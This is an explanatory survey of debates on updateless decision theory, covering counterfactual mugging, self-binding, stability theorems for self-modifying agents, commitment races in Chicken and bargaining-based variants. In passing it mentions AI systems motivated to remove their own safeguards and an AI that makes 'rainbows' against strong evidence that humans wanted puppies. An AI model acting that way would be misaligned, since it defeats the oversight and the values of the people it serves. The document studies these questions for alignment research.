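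Some philosophers do not fault a decision theory when its followers would gain by binding themselves. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she loses 10. Taking each piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had taken none. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number of pieces. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame her inability to bind herself rather than her decision theory.

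Under the general claim, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, bad results that arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves don't count against a theory. The principle would also excuse an agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, since the same agent would commit to paying before the toss if it could. Meacham rejects the principle, partly because it resembles an earlier defence of decision theory that Meacham also finds problematic, which relied on letting agents randomise their choices. Anyone who accepts the principle can grant every step of the reflective-consistency argument and still see no reason to be updateless.

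### Dynamic consistency without paying

A commenter raised another objection in a 2024 LessWrong discussion about whether agents that want to commit to paying, but later refuse, are unstable. The commenter pointed out that an agent using sophisticated choice, the standard philosophical account of choice over time, is dynamically consistent. Such an agent predicts what it will do later and makes only plans that it will carry out. Before the toss, it foresees that it will refuse to pay, so it never plans to pay and isn't abandoning a plan when it refuses.

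Schwarz describes this definition as the most popular: if an agent may choose a plan at the start, it may still choose the rest of the plan after carrying out the earlier parts. The sophisticated agent satisfies this definition because the plan to pay was never open to it. A naive agent, which plans to pay without considering whether it actually will, violates it.

Dai replied that the important question is whether an agent that could switch to any decision theory would keep its own, and suggested calling this "self-endorsement". A sophisticated agent apparently would not keep its own. Before learning how the coin fell, it would turn itself into an agent that pays, and on Diffractor's stakes it would pay up to 50 cents to do so. Reflective consistency is self-endorsement in this sense, so the commenter's example doesn't refute the standard argument, though it does show that an agent can follow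 through on all its plans without being updateless.

The commenter agreed that sophisticated choice might undermine itself, but thought this could depend on how one interprets the theory. Philosophers already discuss whether a decision theory should be self-recommending, meaning that it counts itself among the theories an agent may use. The commenter also objected to defining a stable agent as one that acts just as it would if it could commit itself. An agent that refuses to act this way is unstable by that definition, but showing that this is a defect takes a separate argument.

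*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) accepts inconsistency so that an agent can learn. Consistency is normally a good standard because inconsistent agents lose money to anyone who exploits them. But an agent that keeps acting on sufficiently mistaken early beliefs may never discover its mistake. The post therefore favours "Son of EDT", the agent that evidential decision theory (EDT) would turn itself into. EDT ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be, and here the agent uses it to choose commitments based on everything it currently knows. The agent should succeed in Newcomb-like problems that it anticipates. The post concedes that EDT doesn't endorse itself and that a newly created agent might commit too early, rewriting itself while it still knows almost nothing.

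### When updateless agents keep their theory

The arguments so far concern whether a stable agent must be updateless. The converse is that an updateless agent is stable, meaning it has no reason to change how it decides. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport knew of no published proof of this for updateless decision theory before their own. They describe their proofs as mathematical sketches and hope that such results will eventually help ensure that AI systems aren't motivated to remove their own safeguards.

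In the model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a particular way to certain later observations. The model assumes that every policy that includes such actions has exactly one "effective policy", which has the same outward behaviour but no self-modification. For example, if the original policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, the effective policy has it only pretend to, and then act as the rewiring would have made it act.

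Their first theorem is that an agent using the repaired version of UDT, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem assumes that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy, so any policy that involves self-modification has the same expected utility as some policy without it. In the mugging, for example, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself to pay, because it can adopt a policy of paying. The theorem allows the agent to be indifferent, so it doesn't rule out self-modification.

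Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this theorem because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, so no part of it has to trust another. A realistic agent can't work out all its future actions in advance and has to trust its later self without knowing exactly what that self will do. They therefore turn to Dai's first version of UDT, which chooses each action separately. This version can fail to coordinate its actions, which would give it a reason to change into the repaired version. Their second theorem rules this out by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent will judge each action in that policy at least as good too. Given this and the earlier fairness assumption, the agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues call the coordination assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it nearly amounts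 to assuming that the agent trusts itself.

The third theorem replaces this with five narrower assumptions:

- Each self-modification forces exactly one response, to a different observation, and can't force further self-modification.
- A self-modification is worth the same as pretending to make it while already being disposed to give the forced response.
- The agent's best response to one observation stays best when it also makes its best choice, without self-modification, at another.
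- The agent is certain that it follows this version of UDT, though it needn't know what it will choose.
- The agent expects at least as much from a later choice that it knows only as "whatever maximises expected utility" as it would if it knew which action that was.

Together, these assumptions again imply that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. The paper calls the last assumption too strong and compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also needs an agent that can reason about its own expectations, which the paper says is hard to achieve without contradiction. An appendix proves a variant in which learning one of the agent's actions never changes which action is best elsewhere.

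These theorems all give conditions under which updateless agents are stable, but none proves that only updateless agents are stable. They also don't cover agents that are uncertain about their own computations, such as an agent in a counterlogical mugging. Demski and colleagues offer only conjectures about these agents. An updateless policy needs a list of possible observations, but it isn't clear what counts as an observation when a logical inductor only computes for longer. Demski and colleagues propose using its entire set of prices. A statement that lists all those prices is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced so far, so they adapt unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat that adds rules for such long sentences.

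Under Eisenstat's rules, today's price of a sentence must equal the average of the prices it might have tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities today. Each change in prices then becomes an ordinary Bayesian update, which would supply the averaging step missing from Diffractor's proof. But an inductor can satisfy the rules by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, and it would then have given any change probability zero. Demski and colleagues regard the proposal as incomplete for this reason, and conjecture that further constraints on the inductor's beliefs would yield a stability theorem.

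## How much an agent should know before it fixes its policy

Under Diffractor's inequality, an agent should learn everything that no predictor will penalize it for knowing before choosing its policy. To do this, it must know in advance which knowledge is safe. In policy selection, this depends on the function f, because an agent with time for n stages of logical induction commits to a policy at the early stage f(n).

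Suppose the agent has time for a million stages, and a digit of π becomes predictable at stage 5,000. If f(n) is n/10, the agent chooses its policy at stage 100,000, when it already knows the digit, and it refuses to pay if it has lost. If f(n) is √n, it chooses at stage 1,000, when the odds are still even, and it pays. If f(n) is log₂ n, it would pay even on much easier digits, but it chooses at about stage 20, when the market has hardly begun to correct its foolish traders. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* accepts this as a trade-off, since an agent that pays on easier coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously. Demski would be surprised if there were a principled way to choose f, but expects that something formal can be said about the choice.

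Sometimes an agent should fix its policy before it knows that it exists. In another of Demski's cases, a creator inspects an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. It sees a reason to plant only while it is still unsure whether the creator will run it. If its starting beliefs include sense data or axioms about itself, it can infer at once that it exists, so there may be no stage early enough for it to fix the right policy.

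Demski was fairly sure that no choice of f solves the Troll Bridge problem. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as one of the random experiments it uses to learn what its policies are worth. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, so crossing would lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion and stops crossing deliberately, although doing so would have been safe. A slow f delays this proof, but the agent eventually finds it as long as f keeps growing. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and a commenter doubted it.

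### Clashing commitments

Another commenter on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposed an extra level of delegation, in which stage f(f(n)) decides how stage f(n) will choose a policy for stage n. Martín Soto, who had tried something similar while working with Demski, replied that extra levels give more protection against harmful knowledge but also let a very early stage make more silly decisions. Adding levels also doesn't settle how fast f should grow.

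Soto argues that this problem has no general solution. An agent that has updated on too little information has foolish beliefs, but if it updates on too much, it learns the coin's outcome. To stop in the right place, it would already need to know which information is worth having, either from having thought about everything or from having started with a lucky prior. It also can't learn everything and then decide what to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

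In February 2024, Soto extended the argument to agents that predict each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. In this example, if only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 10, and if both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. A driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability q expects 11q − 10 from going straight and q − 1 from swerving, so going straight is better if q is above 0.9. Two updateless drivers who both start at q = 0.95 will commit to going straight and crash.

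More thought might have corrected the drivers' beliefs, but each has a reason not to let its action depend on further thought. A driver who will swerve on learning that the other is committed gives the other a reason to commit first. A driver can learn what the other will do just by thinking about the other's incentives, so the race to commit can begin before either has observed anything. MIRI's functional decision theory does not prevent this, because an agent following it commits at once if doing so is best under its distribution P.

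Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. Such an agent reacts to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant, unless someone punishes it merely for having learned something. Soto agreed, and said that the question was which actions should depend on which information. A driver can watch the other car and still have decided beforehand to ignore what it sees. Letting actions depend on information helps an agent respond well but also lets others exploit it, and agents with different priors will weigh the benefit and the risk differently. Yudkowsky is right about how these agents treat information, but two such drivers could still crash, since each could watch the other all the way and ignore what it sees.

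A commenter suggested that a driver facing an opponent committed to going straight should also go straight, just often enough to make bullying unprofitable. With the payoffs above, a driver who always goes straight gets 1 − 11r on average if the other goes straight with probability r. If the two toss a coin to decide who swerves, each gets 0 on average, so bullying is worse for the bully than the coin toss whenever r is above 1/11. Soto replied that an opponent could in turn punish anyone whose idea of fairness differed from its own, and that the success of this strategy would again depend on what each side believed at the start.

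Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. As a machine gets better at Go, it beats humans more easily but has no better chance against a copy of itself, and Soto thinks coordinating with equally capable rivals is more like playing the copy. Soto gave a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences will settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and avoid such races.

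### Updating on computations only

One commenter on Soto's argument proposed that an agent update on the results of computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it still pays in counterfactual mugging with a physical coin. It refuses to pay in counterlogical mugging, but the commenter expected such cases to be rare and thought the agent could prepare for them with a special commitment.

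Soto objected that there is no sharp line between computational and empirical information, a point taken from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Soto also argued that even if all agents drew the line in the same place, some might still try to gain an advantage by refusing to update on certain computations. An agent could safely give up that advantage only if it were confident that others would too. Soto added that the special commitment raises the original problem again, because the agent has to make it before it has thought much about anything.

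The commenter answered that an agent with a prior over universes and a channel for observations can treat whatever it calculates internally as computation. This is a good reply to the first objection, because each agent can follow the rule even if they draw the line between observation and computation in different places. The commenter also asked for a realistic bargaining case in which logical updatelessness helps, and was willing to lose some value by doing without it.

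The loss may be larger than the commenter acknowledges. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can work out the weaker predictor's forecast by computation alone. An agent that updates on all its computations will take both boxes and get $1,000 instead of $1 million. The rule also goes further than Diffractor's 2018 argument, in which the agent should update on an auxiliary bit but not on the bit that decides the mugging.

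### Mistakes that an updateless agent keeps

An updateless agent that fixes its policy too early may never recover from a bad start, as Cole Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. If an agent should keep every commitment it would have made earlier, it is unclear how much earlier. Wyeth thinks the strongest version goes back to before the agent existed, since others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point it would know nothing about the universe beyond what pure reason could establish. Updatelessness about mathematics makes this worse, because one early mathematical error could then make the agent follow a stupid strategy forever.

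Wyeth's alternative, Son of EDT, starts with an agent that applies evidential decision theory to policies. The agent may need to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should modify itself, and each modification can draw on what it has learned by then. It therefore commits when it first sees a reason to, instead of at a fixed f. This is likely to happen later than an arbitrary early stage, but there is no guarantee that it will be late enough. Wyeth calls the scheme "highly heuristic and ramshackle".

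In August 2024, Demski gave a more concrete example of a lasting mistake. Suppose an agent's prior includes a Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone with a policy of updating in the ordinary way. At Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying in counterfactual mugging is worth $4,950. If the agent gives Lizard World a probability of 0.001, paying on Earth adds about $4,945 to its expected value, so a lizard reward of $5 million is enough to make it refuse. It still refuses after seeing that it is on Earth, because it never removes Lizard World from the calculation. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior will contain many such worlds.

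Dai objected that ordinary Bayesian agents have a similar problem, since they might give a high prior to a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Dai argued that a reasonable prior would solve both problems. Demski replied that UDT has both. Another commenter suggested that worlds rewarding a policy might be balanced by worlds penalising it. Demski admitted overstating the danger but did not expect all the rewards and penalties to cancel. Dai's answer also requires the agent's designer to find a reasonable prior, which is as hard as choosing the right f.

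### Letting the prior change

Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author writing as SMK proposed open-minded updatelessness in July 2023. It is meant to avoid lasting mistakes by letting the agent revise its prior. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes it as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. In the original version, the agent may revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had overlooked, or when it reconsiders how one should set priors. An agent that had never considered No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, could add No-mega to its prior even after the coin had fallen, but the fall of the coin would not itself be a reason to revise.

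Soto thinks this helps an agent choose good partial commitments but doesn't remove the trade-off. SMK answered that the theory can itself recommend stopping if the agent knows a specific reason why keeping to its policy could do harm, and that if the agent knows of no such reason, assuming that continuing is harmful would be arbitrary.

Demski's defence begins with a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week, always on the same coin toss. Omega asks for 100 dollars each time, and would have paid 10,000 dollars each time if the coin had landed the other way. An agent following UDT has as much reason to make the hundredth payment as the first, so it pays forever. Demski suspects that many people would begin to feel foolish for paying, especially if the bet depended on a digit of π instead of a coin.

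One way to justify stopping is to treat the two outcomes of the toss as parties to a bargain. Suppose that Omega will come only five times, the agent starts with 500 dollars, and it chooses how many times to pay, k, so as to maximise the product of what it ends up with in each outcome:

(500 − 100k) × (500 + 10,000k)

With k = 1, the product is 4.2 million. It rises to 6.15 million at k = 2, falls to 6.1 million at k = 3, and reaches zero at k = 5, where the losing side has nothing left. The agent therefore pays twice and then refuses, whereas UDT would pay all five times.

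Demski calls this analysis hand-wavy. The winning side has nothing to offer the losing side in return, so Demski has to imagine the payments as part of some larger agreement. The refusal also has little to do with learning. If the agent starts with 5,000 dollars, it pays all five times under the same rule.

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns the bargaining idea into a definite proposal and illustrates it with an AI system that is unsure what humans value. Humans value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and the system will soon be able to find out which. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If people care only about their own universe, making whatever they turn out to value has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of 50,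 so UDT picks the policy of learning what humans value and making that.

The result changes if people also care about what would have happened in the other case. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors" and credits Diffractor (private communication) with discovering and naming them. If, under each hypothesis about their values, humans care equally about both universes, always making rainbows is worth ½ × 200 = 100, while the policy that learns is still worth 95. UDT therefore makes rainbows even when it has overwhelming evidence that humans wanted puppies.

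Demski's remedy starts from a default policy, which is whatever an agent that updates would do. The system then looks for the policy that maximises the product of every hypothesis's gain over the default. In the example, the default gives 90 to the puppy hypothesis and 100 to the rainbow hypothesis. More rainbows would mean fewer puppies, so no change benefits both hypotheses, and the system keeps to the default of making puppies if humans value puppies.

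A commenter thought UDT was right all along, because if neither hypothesis makes value depend on which universe is real, the system should make whatever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed, provided that the even odds are the best description of human preferences. If the odds instead express uncertainty about the values humans really have, Demski prefers a policy that does well by those values, whichever they are. The commenter and Demski therefore disagree about whether a prior can be wrong in a way the agent should correct, and the case for open-minded updatelessness depends on the answer.

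Another commenter pointed out that the formula can also reward losses, because two losses multiply to a positive number. In the example, making nothing loses 90 under one hypothesis and 100 under the other, for a score of 9,000. The system therefore has to exclude policies that are worse under any hypothesis. If two hypotheses value policies in exactly opposite ways, any gain under one is a loss under the other. The product is then zero for every permitted policy, so the formula can't favor improvements under the remaining hypotheses. Demski acknowledges this weakness and notes that very broad sets of hypotheses, which are common in machine learning, may leave no room for such improvements.

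### What an agent cannot plan for

Diffractor later wrote a sequence about adapting UDT to agents with limited computing power. It begins by showing how much computation UDT can require. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, a five-step task has 31 possible situations in which the agent must choose an action, and so 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, policies. A sixth step raises this to about nine billion billion. Diffractor attributes a decade of slow progress on UDT partly to researchers' reluctance to restrict the environments an agent might face. If they allow every way in which a predictor could respond to a policy, no learning method can do well in all of those environments.

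The sequence then divides what an agent learns into plannable and unplanned observations. An observation is plannable if the agent can decide in advance how to react to it, such as the result of a coin flip. But to choose among plans, the agent has to calculate quantities such as each plan's expected utility, and the results affect what it does. These results are unplanned observations because the plans don't cover them. The agent could extend its plans to cover them, but it would then have to choose among much larger plans, which would require further calculations whose results those plans don't cover.

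An agent has to update on some computations just to find out which policy is best. This is a stronger reason than any in the 2018 post to doubt that an agent can be fully updateless about mathematics. It does not depend on Omega spoofing anything or on what counterlogicals mean.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* (Diffractor, 2024) also extends the argument for learning first to logical inductors, which the 2018 proof did not strictly cover. Under certain assumptions, an inductor comes to expect to do better by thinking longer before it acts. The most doubtful assumption is that committing to an action now never looks better than the agent expects that action to look later. This fails if the agent expects its later self to misjudge the action, or if it faces an opponent who can see a commitment made now but cannot predict what the later self will do.

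Diffractor answers the question of f with a rule about which self to trust. The agent uses its current beliefs for the ordinary consequences of an action. For effects on outcomes that did not happen, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that did not yet know which outcome would happen. Earlier selves knew less and would have preferred to wait, while later ones would see no point in helping an outcome they had ruled out. Diffractor also rejects relying on a self from another timeline, partly because there is no objective fact about what one would believe if the digits of π were different. The 2018 post reached the same view.

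The rule picks the policy that earns the most in both versions of the 2018 example with two bits. If Omega's counterfactual doesn't change the auxiliary bit, the latest self that doesn't know the mugging bit has already seen the auxiliary bit, so the agent pays only when the auxiliary bit is 1. If the counterfactual changes both bits, the policy is chosen by the earlier self that knew neither, and the agent pays only when the auxiliary bit is 0. When the agent fixes its policy therefore depends on what its action affects, whereas f(n) is the same for every problem.

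To apply the rule, the agent still needs to estimate which outcomes its action affects. Diffractor reduces the work by having past selves track only how a later action changes their overall expected utility, not how it changes every other situation. With two actions and two observations over 20 steps, this takes about 2 million numbers instead of about 2 trillion. The constraints are also soft, so an agent that made a promise with one life at stake may break it to save the world. Diffractor is still somewhat confused about when to trust a past self, and considers the assumptions behind the optimality result worryingly strong.

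In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) promised an algorithm in the eighth post of a ten-post sequence, but LessWrong lists only five posts, the last dated 18 April 2024. By then, Diffractor had not gotten the method to work with a logical inductor.

Soto and Demski disagree about where research should go. Soto would give up on a general formula and study the priors and environments that humans actually have, looking for kinds of information that are usually safe to learn. Demski wants to know which AI designs would keep their decision procedure once they could change it, and thinks general theory can still help. Demski expects the theory's main conclusions to survive as its assumptions become more realistic, much as most of Newtonian gravity's predictions survived general relativity.
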